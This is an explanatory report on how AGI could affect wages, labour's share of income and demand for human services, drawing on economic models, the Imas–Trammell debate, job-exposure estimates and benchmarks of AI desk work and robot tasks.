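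In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that copies of AI might multiply much faster than factories and railways, and that in the long run everyone would compete for a fixed amount of land and energy. If all workers were human, wages could not stay below the cost of food, because workers would starve and labour would become scarce again. AI workers need no food, so this floor would disappear. Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100 years.

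The size of this effect depends on how important the fixed resources are. In Barnett's type of formula, if land receives 10% of income, and both capital and the number of workers (human and artificial) grow a thousandfold, wages only halve. Doubling the productivity of technology would offset that fall. Barnett expects technological progress to outweigh the effect for many years, but points out that progress can't continue forever, since growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹. This is weak evidence about the next 20 years, though the argument is strong for the very distant future.

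Restrepo answers that the combined income from wages, land and similar resources would still rise. This helps only workers who own some land. Similarly, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse but most people to live far better from investments and government payments. They run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this view, but living standards can rise even when wages fall.

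### Gradual and sudden change

Wages would follow very different paths depending on whether compute or software limited automation. If the software existed but compute was scarce, firms would automate a task only when they could spare the compute, so workers would move out of it gradually. Their pay would dip each time machines took over one of their tasks, but total wages would keep rising.

If compute were plentiful and software were the obstacle, firms would automate a task as soon as somebody worked out how. Workers with skills that machines still lacked could earn very high pay, then suddenly lose much of it. In the bread and wine example, the drop from 1 to 0.83 would happen on the day AI learned to make wine.

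In Korinek and Suh's simulations, if machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are over. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse at first because there are not yet enough machines to make the remaining human work valuable. They begin to recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up.

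Slowing automation could prevent the collapse. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society might keep for people although machines could do them. With enough such jobs, wages keep growing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had.

### Could compute run short?

Labour's share tends to zero only if compute never stops growing. In the first table's example, workers would keep 10% of income indefinitely if compute stopped growing at 900 units. Thompson and colleagues doubt that growth will continue as before. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Graphics chips, on which most AI runs, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Between 2014 and 2023,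 better algorithms had the same effect on language models as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, compared with 45-fold from more efficient chips.

Investors could also stop adding compute before they reach any physical limit. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) points out that rapid progress makes last year's equipment obsolete, so owners need a high return to keep replacing it. If returns fall below that level, investment stops growing, and labour's share of income might settle at 30% or 40%, still far below today's level of about 60%.

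Machines may take over physical work later than desk work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds that movement and perception, which come easily to people, take machines a great deal of computation. If machines could never do some essential physical work, labour would keep a constant share of income (50% in Bara's example). If machines instead needed ten million times as much compute for physical work as for desk work, they would take over desk work after about 12 years and physical work after 92.

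The dates cannot be used as forecasts. Bara uses an estimate of the world's computing capacity per second as the capacity per year. Correcting this alone would bring the automation of physical work forward from year 92 to about year six. The example also has only about 500,000 full-time workers, and a realistic number would push the date back again. These problems do not affect the general point that workers keep a share of income for as long as machines cannot do something essential.

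### Can enough compute replace the human touch?

Restrepo assumes that AGI can do social work too. He argues that enough compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks, and in his model the human touch makes a task more expensive to automate but not impossible. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He doubts that many people would insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would refuse superhuman medical care for a sick child because it lacked the human touch.

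The argument is convincing when people want a result, such as a cure, but weaker when they want a person to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom people watch for their struggle and achievement. They add that the economy could still grow without limit, because that doesn't require AI to do every task. But it would no longer be certain that all income eventually goes to compute.

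They also criticise how the model treats spending. Its formula turns work directly into consumers' well-being and assumes that doubling all the work doubles the well-being. But as people get richer, they spend a growing share of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment. The model leaves out this pattern, which is one of the main reasons to expect spending to shift to personal services, so it cannot test whether that shift will happen.

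In the slides, Restrepo replies that human art and sport would have to compete with entertainment made by AI, and that cultures differ in what they admire, so the American football star Tom Brady would be poor in Colombia. He argues that even if everyone valued some human art without limit, it would make only a few people rich. That is plausible for stars, because millions of people can watch the same match. It applies much less to childcare, because one person can look after only a few children at a time. If parents kept insisting on a human carer and paid more as they grew richer, the money would have to be shared among a very large number of workers.

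## Models of demand for services that people want from people

Economists call the long-run movement of spending and workers between industries structural change. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, as Imas points out, although Americans eat at least as much. Farms became so productive that food got cheap, and people spent what they saved on factory goods and later on services. The case for personal services is that AI will make most other products cheap, as tractors did with food, and people will spend what they save on personal services.

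### Income and prices

An economy with 100 workers shows the two reasons spending and jobs move. An hour's work produces either a shirt or a piano lesson. People buy equal numbers of each, so 50 workers make shirts and 50 teach. Machines then let a shirt-maker produce ten shirts an hour. Teachers must still earn as much as shirt-makers, or they would change jobs, so a lesson now costs as much as ten shirts. If people still buy one lesson for every shirt, 91 workers must teach and only nine make shirts. This is Baumol's cost disease, the rise in the relative price of services whose productivity grows slowly.

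Now suppose that teachers become ten times as productive too. A lesson costs one shirt again, so there is no cost disease, but everybody is ten times richer. If people want only four times as many shirts but 16 times as many lessons, the economy needs 20 shirt-makers and 80 teachers. This shift is called the income effect, and its strength depends on the income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by one per cent.

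*Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) estimated both effects from household surveys and the post-war records of 39 countries. When the average American household increases its total spending by 10%, it spends about 4% more on farm products, 8% more on manufactured goods and 12% more on services. The table shows each effect's share of the job shifts that the paper's model predicts within countries.

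| Movement of jobs | Income effect alone | Price effect alone |
|---|---|---|
| Between farming and manufacturing | 98% | 2% |
| Between manufacturing and services | 84% | 27% |

The figures for services add up to more than 100% because incomes and relative prices tend to change together. If all of the overlap is attributed to prices, income still explains 73%, or 64% in the rich countries of the OECD.

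Other accounts give figures higher than the paper's 73%. Imas writes that income effects explain over 75% of the observed pattern, and Comin said over 90% in Dartmouth's *New Study Finds That Income, Not Prices, Drives the Economy*. The 73% covers only the changes that the paper's model predicts, and that model reproduces 57% of the variation in service jobs relative to manufacturing jobs. The economist Timo Boppart, using a different formula for demand, found that income and prices mattered about equally in the United States. Income has clearly been important, but its estimated share depends on the model.

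These estimates also compare services with goods rather than people with machines. Services include telecommunications, finance and information technology. People supplied most services in the past because machines couldn't, so we can't tell from the record what customers would have chosen if machines had been as good.

The income effect alone is also slow. If personal services take 20% of spending and have an income elasticity of 1.2, incomes must rise 32-fold before that share reaches 40%. A large price change works faster. If machine-made products fell to a tenth of their present price relative to personal services, the share would rise from 20% to 44% even without an income effect. This calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, close to Comin and colleagues' estimate for the 39 countries. Baumol's cost disease may therefore matter more under AI than it did in the past.

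The cost disease protects only work that machines don't take over. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which data let machines do a growing range of tasks. If that range stayed fixed, the cost disease would push capital's share of income towards zero. But the range widens until it covers every task, so capital's share rises to 100%. Personal services can escape this only if customers refuse to have machines provide them.

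### What Imas predicts

Imas argues that customers will refuse automation in a large part of the economy. He opens with Starbucks, which automated more and more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Coffee is easy to make by machine, so he concludes that customers were also paying for something besides the coffee.

He expects spending on such things to grow with income because desire depends partly on comparison. People want what others want, and want it more if others can't have it. Unlike the need for shirts, a household's desire to be ahead of its neighbours is never satisfied. In his experiments, which used products such as art prints, exclusivity raised the amount people would pay, but by less when AI had been involved.

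Imas predicts that, as AI makes standard products cheap, a growing share of spending and jobs in rich countries will go to the relational sector, which includes care, teaching, therapy, hospitality and crafts. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may shrink, but says it will remain substantial.

Relational services can take a growing share of spending while labour's share of income falls, as predicted. Suppose these services take 20% of spending and pay 70% of their revenue to workers, while the rest of the economy pays 57.5%. Labour's share is then 60%. If relational services grow to half of all spending, and automation cuts the portion paid to workers in the rest of the economy to 5%, labour's share falls to 37.5%. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) describes the same two forces in public services. Automation lowers labour's share within each sector, while a shift of spending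 towards labour-intensive public services raises the overall share. The government decides how much of these services to provide, which matters because taxpayers fund much of the teaching and care on Imas's list.

The theory of exclusivity explains demand for handmade suits better than demand for nursing, since patients don't usually want a nurse in order to have something other people can't. Imas told Patel that people also prefer empathy and connection, and most of the jobs in his argument depend on that preference. He estimates that these sectors employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, but this includes workers whom customers wouldn't mind seeing replaced by machines, such as a hospital's billing clerks. A human maker also doesn't always add value. In the market experiment in *Creative destruction* (2026), labelling computer games as human-made did not raise what buyers would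 pay.

Imas limits his claim to rich countries. Poorer countries have grown by making standard products for rich ones. If AI makes those products more cheaply, poorer countries may lose the income that would pay for relational services.

### How a weak preference can dominate spending

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that labour's share could approach 100% even if people care little about human services. A consumer's satisfaction is

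u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods per person, L is the amount of human service and e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human services can never add more than 1. People can live well with no human services at all.

Prices in a competitive market are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit gives. That is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services. The number of people doesn't grow, so L stays at 1, and labour's share of spending is

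e^(−1) ÷ (e^(−1) + 10K × e^(−K))

| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Price of one, in units of human service | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 99% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the quantity of machine-made goods rises tenfold while their price falls by a factor of about 8,000. People end up spending almost everything on human services, although these provide only 6% of their satisfaction. Similarly, water matters far more than diamonds, but it is so plentiful that another glass is worth very little.

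Human service is also a luxury in this example. When K is 5 and nearly everyone has a budget of 1, a person with a budget below 0.38 buys only machine-made goods. A person with a budget of 1 spends about half of it on human services, and a very rich person spends about five sixths. Standard growth models leave out both effects because they usually assume that rich and poor people divide their spending in the same way, and that the relative price of capital goods and consumer goods stays constant. If robots can build robots but can't replace a singer, the price of a robot falls relative to the price of a song.

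### Why labour's share might fall anyway

Trammell doesn't expect this, mainly because he thinks the ceiling of 10 will rise as people invent new things to want. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicts that people will one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and will spend all their extra income on singers. A thousand years later, the share spent on singers is still close to zero, because people now also want cars and smartphones, which no number of horses can replace.

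A second formula in the essay captures this:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

N is the range of machine-made products. With N and K both at 10, labour's share is 9%. If K rises to 100 and N stays at 10 because nobody invents new products, the share rises to 99%. If N also rises to 100, the share falls to 1%. Labour's share therefore depends almost entirely on whether the invention of new products keeps pace with production.

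The history of computing contains evidence for both possibilities. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, so uses for computing did not keep up with supply. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel adds that this may have changed. An H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though newer chips were much better, because smarter AI had made each chip more useful.

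Human attention is not the only thing that will stay scarce. So will natural beaches, minerals and historical artefacts, and people could spend the money they save on cheap products on any of these. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up slightly less, and wages in that sector amount to less than 0.6% of GDP.

Contests can absorb money without limit. If both sides in a lawsuit double their use of AI lawyers, neither gains an advantage, but either would lose ground by cutting back. The same applies to marketing, cybersecurity and weapons. In the simplest case, doubling the supply halves the price, so the share of income spent on the contest stays constant. That would keep labour's share below 100% without pushing it to zero. If the side that spent most always won, as may happen in some wars, the contest could take a growing share of income.

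Some wants may never be satisfied. Trammell's examples include extra years of life and philanthropy by people who think that each additional happy being, perhaps an artificial one, is as valuable as the last. Even if only a few people have such wants, they would save more than others and so own most of the wealth in the long run. He applies the same reasoning to status. Rich people may compete for it by buying human attention, but those who compete over the size of their fortunes will end up with more money.

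The last obstacle is consumers' time. In another of Trammell's formulas, they divide it between machine-made experiences and a human service. Once the machine-made experiences are good enough, people would not take the human service even if it were free. He compares this to travel by horse, which is so slow and bumpy that hardly anyone would go back to it just because it was free.

This argument is strong for concerts and restaurants but weak for childcare, because a parent who hires a nanny gains time. The child could spend those hours with a robot instead, but the parent chooses, and the robot would have to be better for the child as well as more entertaining. Care for people who can't look after themselves is therefore less exposed to this problem than most of the relational sector.

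### Where Imas and Trammell disagree

Imas wrote that Trammell was asking about labour's share in the very long run, while he himself was asking where spending and jobs go once AI makes standard products cheap. Trammell objected in the comments that, if so, his question was the one that mattered for labour's share. He added that new products had cancelled the effects of higher incomes and cheaper goods since the Dark Ages, and that the mathematical note behind Imas's essay left them out.

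Imas replied that performers, such as the singers in Trammell's example, are the wrong comparison. He has in mind jobs like a doctor's or a teacher's, in which the human part becomes the main thing the customer pays for as machines take over the other tasks. He also thinks today's rich are a better guide than medieval lords, because they still spend heavily on human services even though they can choose from a huge range of machine-made products. Trammell answered that they may do so only because nobody has yet invented the products they would prefer. A middle-class American today probably spends a smaller share on human services than a medieval lord did, despite being richer in most other ways.

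Their views moved closer together. Imas accepted that he had overstated the difference between their questions, and Trammell accepted that if medicine and coffee shops are partly relational, spending on the relational sector may have risen a great deal over time and could keep rising.

Imas and Trammell still disagree about how much of a service's price depends on the human. Suppose patients value a visit to a human doctor at £100 and the same visit to a machine at £95. If competition brings the machine's price down to £10, the human doctor can charge at most £15. Health care could then be a huge industry and still pay people very little. If patients valued the machine visit at only £20, the doctor could charge £90. Neither the size of today's care and education sectors, on which Imas relies, nor the tiny share that goes to performers, on which Trammell relies, shows which case is closer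 to the truth. Imas told Patel that economists don't have the data they need, and would have to ask customers what they would pay for each service with and without a human in each role.

Imas and Trammell both cite work by the economist Joachim Hubmer, which offers each of them limited support. Hubmer found that richer American households buy more labour-intensive products, as Imas expects, but that labour's share of income fell anyway because technology created new uses for capital. Trammell's long-run prediction seems more likely if machines become able to do everything. Imas's narrower prediction, that the relational sector will gain jobs while other sectors lose them, could still hold for decades before that.

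### Many servants and few buyers

Both arguments assume that somebody has the money to buy human services. Readers of Imas's essay objected that AI's gains might go to a few owners, with everybody else competing to serve them.

The number of buyers matters less for pay than how much they spend. In the earlier example of a town where output doubles and half the workers lose their jobs, owners receive £6 million a year. If one family gets all of it and spends a tenth on personal services, the 50 people without work could earn £12,000 each. If it spends half, they could earn £60,000. But the number of buyers would affect the kind of work. One rich family has too few children to need 50 nannies, though it might hire gardeners, musicians and guards. Jobs in teaching and childcare need many families with money or a government that pays on their behalf.

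Trammell's first formula gives a less obvious result for a large economy with one owner for every 100 workers. The owners hold all the machine-made goods, the workers have only their labour, and everyone trades at the market price.

| Machine-made goods per owner, before trading | Each worker ends up with | Each owner ends up with | Workers' time spent serving owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 91 | 91% |
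| 1,000 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 1.3% |

In the top row, workers are so short of goods that they spend nearly all their time serving the owners for very little, as the objection describes. In the bottom row, owners have far more than they can use and will give up a great deal for slightly more human attention. Workers sell them about half an hour of a 40-hour week, spend the rest serving one another and live almost as well as the owners. Labour's share of income is 9% in the top row and 99% in the bottom row, the same as it would be if everyone owned the same amount.

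This favourable result no longer holds if owners would rather use their surplus for something else. Patel observes that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers, but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which uses its money to build data centres. An owner who always wants another data centre will not trade 990 units of goods for a little human company. Imas replied that rich people have historically ended up spending or giving away their fortunes, and that they will invest less if returns fall. Trammell and Patel think these fortunes were dispersed largely because the rich died and their heirs or foundations spent the money, and that longer lives or better-run trusts could prevent this.

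Pay can also be low without extreme inequality, if too many people move into the same work. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which programmers write code and other workers provide "prayers", a stand-in for therapy, coaching and similar services. As software becomes more durable, firms need fewer programmers to write new code. The displaced programmers move into prayers, which pushes down everybody's pay. Young people then save less, so there is less money for investment. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point, while wages end up 25% lower. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off. The crowding is a more robust result than the fall in national income, which depends on how much people save and takes generations.

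### Whether demand could collapse

A gloomier possibility is that there will be too few buyers for anything. Brady (2026) describes a widely read scenario by James Van Geelen of the analysis firm Citrini Research and the entrepreneur Alap Shah, in which white-collar workers lose their jobs while the owners of compute grow rich. This produces "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but does little for ordinary spending. In the scenario, American unemployment reaches 10.2% by June 2028 and share prices have fallen by 38%. Displaced professionals crowd into gig work and push down pay there as well. According to Fortune (2026), the scenario depends on white-collar workers accounting for half of American employment and about three quarters of discretionary spending.

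Imas explains the logic with an imaginary island where 100 workers and ten owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines take over fishing, the workers pick coconuts instead and may be better off, because fish are cheap. When machines take over coconuts as well, the workers earn nothing. The owners together want only 200 items a day, so machines that could produce 10,000 stand idle.

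His numerical example starts with a GDP of 100. Workers receive 60% of income and spend 90p of each extra pound, while owners spend 20p. On average, people therefore spend 62p of each extra pound. They also spend 38 regardless of income, so

GDP = 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100

AI then cuts labour's share to 5%, and the average amount people spend from each extra pound of income falls to 23.5p. Lower prices raise the fixed part of spending only slightly, to 40, because people already have most of what they want. GDP falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52. To keep GDP at 100, the fixed part would have to double.

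In this version, whatever the owners save disappears. Normally they would lend or invest it, and somebody would spend it on building things. When Imas adds investment to the model, GDP can stay at 100 only if investment rises from 15% of output to more than 50%. If interest rates can't fall far enough for that, output drops to about 37.

Several things must therefore go wrong together:

- labour's share of income falls very far;
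- the owners reach a firm limit to what they want;
- nobody invents products that tempt them to spend more;
- they don't invest their savings;
- the government doesn't replace the lost incomes.

Imas considers this combination improbable and expects weak demand to slow growth rather than reverse it. One of his reasons is that the rich would still buy relational services after they had enough of everything else, because they want what others can't have. The trading firm Citadel Securities, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026), lists similar conditions: AI would have to spread much faster and replace nearly all labour, with no limit on compute, hardly any new investment and no response from governments. Patel finds the lack of investment especially hard to believe, because owners would want more data centres and chip factories if AI were that capable.

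These objections apply to a lasting collapse. A recession could still happen if many people lost their jobs within a few months, before new investment or government payments made up for their lost spending. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows how this could happen in one industry. A firm that replaces workers keeps the whole saving in wages, but all the firms in the industry share the loss of those workers' spending. Each firm may therefore automate even if all would be better off with less automation. The paper's basic model assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, so it describes a slump in one industry, not the whole economy.

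Much depends on how quickly owners spend their gains. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates that an extra dollar of AI profits, once built into share prices, adds only about 1.6 cents to consumption. People usually spend only a small part of a rise in the value of their shares, so this figure is not comparable with the 20p in Imas's example, which is spending out of income. The estimate still suggests that a stock market boom would do little to replace lost wages.

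If owners of capital invest their income instead of consuming it, total demand need not fall, but it shifts from consumer goods and services to capital goods. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work. Firms supply coffee and childcare because millions of people can pay for them. If income went mostly to owners who wanted more data centres, GDP could grow quickly while paid work in personal services shrank, even if everyone still wanted a human to look after their children.

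## Tests of what AI and robots can do, and estimates of exposed jobs

Economic models rely on assumptions about which tasks machines can do. Researchers investigate this either by rating lists of tasks, which produces exposure scores, or by giving machines actual work and judging the results. Ratings can cover the whole labour market but rest on opinion, while tests measure performance on far fewer tasks.

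### How exposure scores work

Most American exposure studies start from O*NET, a government database that lists the tasks of each occupation. In a 2023 study, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and OpenAI's GPT-4 model rate these tasks. A task counted as directly exposed if a chatbot could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. It counted as indirectly exposed if that would require extra software built around the chatbot. Here is how the method might treat a paralegal, with a simplified task list and invented ratings:

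| Task | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Summarise documents | direct |
| Research earlier cases | direct |
| Draft letters | direct |
| Index case files | indirect |
| Track court deadlines | indirect |
| Check quotations against the evidence | indirect |
| Interview witnesses in person | none |
| Assist the lawyer in court | none |

The paralegal's score is 38% if only direct exposure counts, 56% if indirect exposure counts half, and 75% if it counts in full. Suppose all eight tasks take equal time and AI halves the time for six of them. The job then takes 37.5% fewer hours, so five paralegals can do the work of eight. If the firm gets 60% more work, all eight keep their jobs. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of paralegals will lose their jobs.

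Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half. The best-known earlier estimate, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne in 2013, put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey, Osborne and other researchers judged by hand whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. An algorithm then used those judgements to estimate the risk for 702 occupations, based on features such as the dexterity, originality and care for others each required. The low risk for therapists therefore partly reflects an assumption that machines would be bad at caring. A 2016 study for the OECD, based on the tasks of individual workers instead of whole occupations, put only 9% of American jobs at high risk.

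In 2025, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, estimated that one in four workers worldwide was in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. Only 3.3% were in the most exposed group, which consists largely of clerical jobs. The share with some exposure was 34% in rich countries and 11% in the poorest ones, where fewer people work at desks.

Many forecasts of significant job displacement rely on AI models to judge which tasks AI can do. *AI & Jobs*, by the American campaign group TechEquity, reviewed 28 of the studies that news and opinion articles cite most. Thirteen concluded that AI is causing or will cause significant displacement, and more than half of those used an AI model in this way. Another 13 found the outcome unclear, and two expected new jobs to make up for the losses. TechEquity campaigns against the idea that job losses are inevitable,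 and the models' ratings aren't necessarily wrong. But if models overestimate what AI can do, all the studies that use them will err in the same direction, so agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it seems.

Experienced workers are in a good position to judge how well AI does their work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 of their evaluations, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and found that AI usually improves gradually across many tasks at once and seldom leaps ahead on a few. If that continues, office workers should have some warning, because they would see AI improve at most of their tasks before it can do any entire job.

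### Tests on paid desk work

In GDPval, an OpenAI test, GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals 83% of the time. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, based the tasks on their own jobs. Experts in the same field compared the AI's work with a human's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, from September 2025, the best model won or tied just under half the time.

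Part of that success may have come from presentation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* points out that the early models did much better on spreadsheets, slides and PDFs than on plain text, perhaps because a neat layout impressed the graders. A grader might miss a flaw that a client would eventually notice, such as a missing clause in a well-formatted contract.

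Several developers now have models of nearly equal strength. In *GDPval-AA v2.1*, a version of GDPval run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, and a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. The ratings rank models only against one another, so they can't be converted into a rate of wins against human experts.

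AI does much worse on whole projects. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. They represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 per project, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

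When the index was new in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, or about 39 projects, by July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Stronger models have come out since, so the July result probably understates what AI can do now.

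The gap between 83% and 16% may arise partly because errors accumulate. If a project had ten parts, each with an independent 83% chance of being good enough, all ten would be good enough only 16% of the time. The close match with the actual 16% is a coincidence, since the tests used different models and many freelance projects involve 3D designs, video or sound. But by the same arithmetic, whole-project scores could rise quickly. Raising each part's chance of success to 95% would raise the whole project's to 60%.

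Even whole freelance projects are simpler than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and concluded that high scores would not show that AI could automate an entire profession, because the tasks are clearly defined and largely self-contained. Besides working to a brief as a freelancer does, an architect who runs a practice has to find clients, work out what they want and deal with builders.

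OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's own research, comes closer to an ordinary workplace. It estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers presumably hand over tasks that they expect AI to manage, so agents would probably complete less than 46% of all the researchers' work. Results also varied widely between tasks within this one occupation. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of new models, but failed 75% of the time at writing complex code to run finished ones.

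The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Few employers would spend that much on an accountant's assistant. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, and prices for a given level of ability tend to fall, so this figure is a poor guide to future costs.

### Tests of physical work

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models by having them control a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task ten times in new rooms with different lighting and layouts.

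OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to its goal. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

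The models are often better at interpreting a task than at carrying it out. Xinzhiyuan's *Upset at RoboColiseum*, an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a simulation in which four leading language models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and judging space, but lost to it at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it perfectly after being told to hold the handles. In one set of trials, tasks took an average of 32 minutes when the model got feedback on how its movements had differed from the plan, and 58 minutes when it did not.

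Results also depend on how an AI model is connected to the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. A low score may therefore reflect how the model was connected as much as a lack of ability.

Google DeepMind has tried its robot models in working car factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the latest of them in November. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the production line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, but Phoenix Tech's *DeepMind Releases Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they took or the speed of the line. If the robot handled one bracket a minute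 and each counted as a trial, it would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift.

The new model's laboratory results were more uneven. Zhidongxi's *Google Brings Out Its Strongest Robot Model* (2026) gives success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox (up from 0% for the previous model), 75% for moving a hanging mug to a table (up from 29%), and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan (up from 0%).

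Robots are improving quickly and in sudden jumps. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Robots made no measurable progress on tasks that require precision for a year, then improved sharply. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, calculates that at this pace the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots within a year. Three months is a short basis for a one-year projection, and Playground also reports that robots are still slow and fail at most real-world tasks.

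Experts have underestimated robots before. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he expected that robots would need a sense of touch to insert a key or spread peanut butter. A robot from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. Its software learned from recordings of a person steering the robot through each task hundreds of times.

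### From a test score to a job

A customer who tries AI first and hires a person if it fails may save money even when AI usually fails. Suppose an AI attempt at a $600 freelance project costs $20 and checking the result costs $50. If the AI has a 16.1% chance of success, the average cost is $70 plus 83.9% of $600, or $573, which saves only 4%. If checking costs more than $77, the customer loses money on average. If the chance of success rises to 50%, with checking still at $50, the average cost falls to $370. Small improvements in AI may therefore have little effect on hiring until AI succeeds often enough, or checking is cheap enough, to make the attempt worthwhile.

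The same is true of robots. Playground projects a cost of about $12 for each of those hardest tasks. A person paid $20 an hour does a ten-minute task for $3.33, so to compete on cost, the robot would have to become much cheaper or do tasks that take a person more than half an hour.

Reliability matters more in a job than in a test, because some mistakes have far worse consequences than others. A dropped plate and a dropped patient each count as one failure in a success rate, but a care provider would be liable for the patient's injuries and might refuse to use a robot that failed once in a thousand lifts.

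GDPval's graders don't know whether a person or an AI did the work. That is the right way to measure quality, but it means GDPval can't show whether customers would mind getting the work from AI, and the argument that personal services will remain depends on customers preferring people.

Exposure scores also don't show how quickly employers will act. The European Training Foundation's *The Impact of AI on Labour Markets* (2026) concludes that theoretical estimates often exaggerate job losses because they measure whether automation is technically possible, not whether it is profitable or politically acceptable. Scores can also be too low, because AI agents may now easily do tasks that seemed beyond the chatbots of 2023.

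### Desk work and hands-on work

The table compares the best results, with rough estimates of how long a person would need.

| Test | A person's time | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | about 7 hours | 83% |
| Remote Labor Index | about 25 hours | 16% |
| OpenAI's research tasks | 2–4 hours | 46% |
| Simulated humanoid | minutes | 61% |
| Mercedes-Benz trial | a minute or so | 96% |

Robots and AI doing desk work score similar percentages, but on tasks of very different difficulty. The desk tasks take trained professionals hours or days, while a child could do most of the robot tasks. AI still can't load a washing machine, though it can now do a good deal of highly paid office work.

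This gap matters more for some personal services than for others. Dressing a frail person involves soft fabric, as laundry does, and a body that moves and can be hurt. Carers and hairdressers are therefore much safer from automation today than paralegals, regardless of whether customers prefer a human. But robot performance has jumped recently, so it is risky to assume this will last for a whole career.

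Therapy and tutoring consist mostly of talking, which AI can do without a robot. The physical limits of robots therefore give these jobs almost no protection, and whether the jobs survive depends much more on what clients want and what the law requires. Tests of desk work measure little of the human side of these jobs. GDPval, for example, includes social workers, but it tests the documents they produce, not how they talk to a frightened family.

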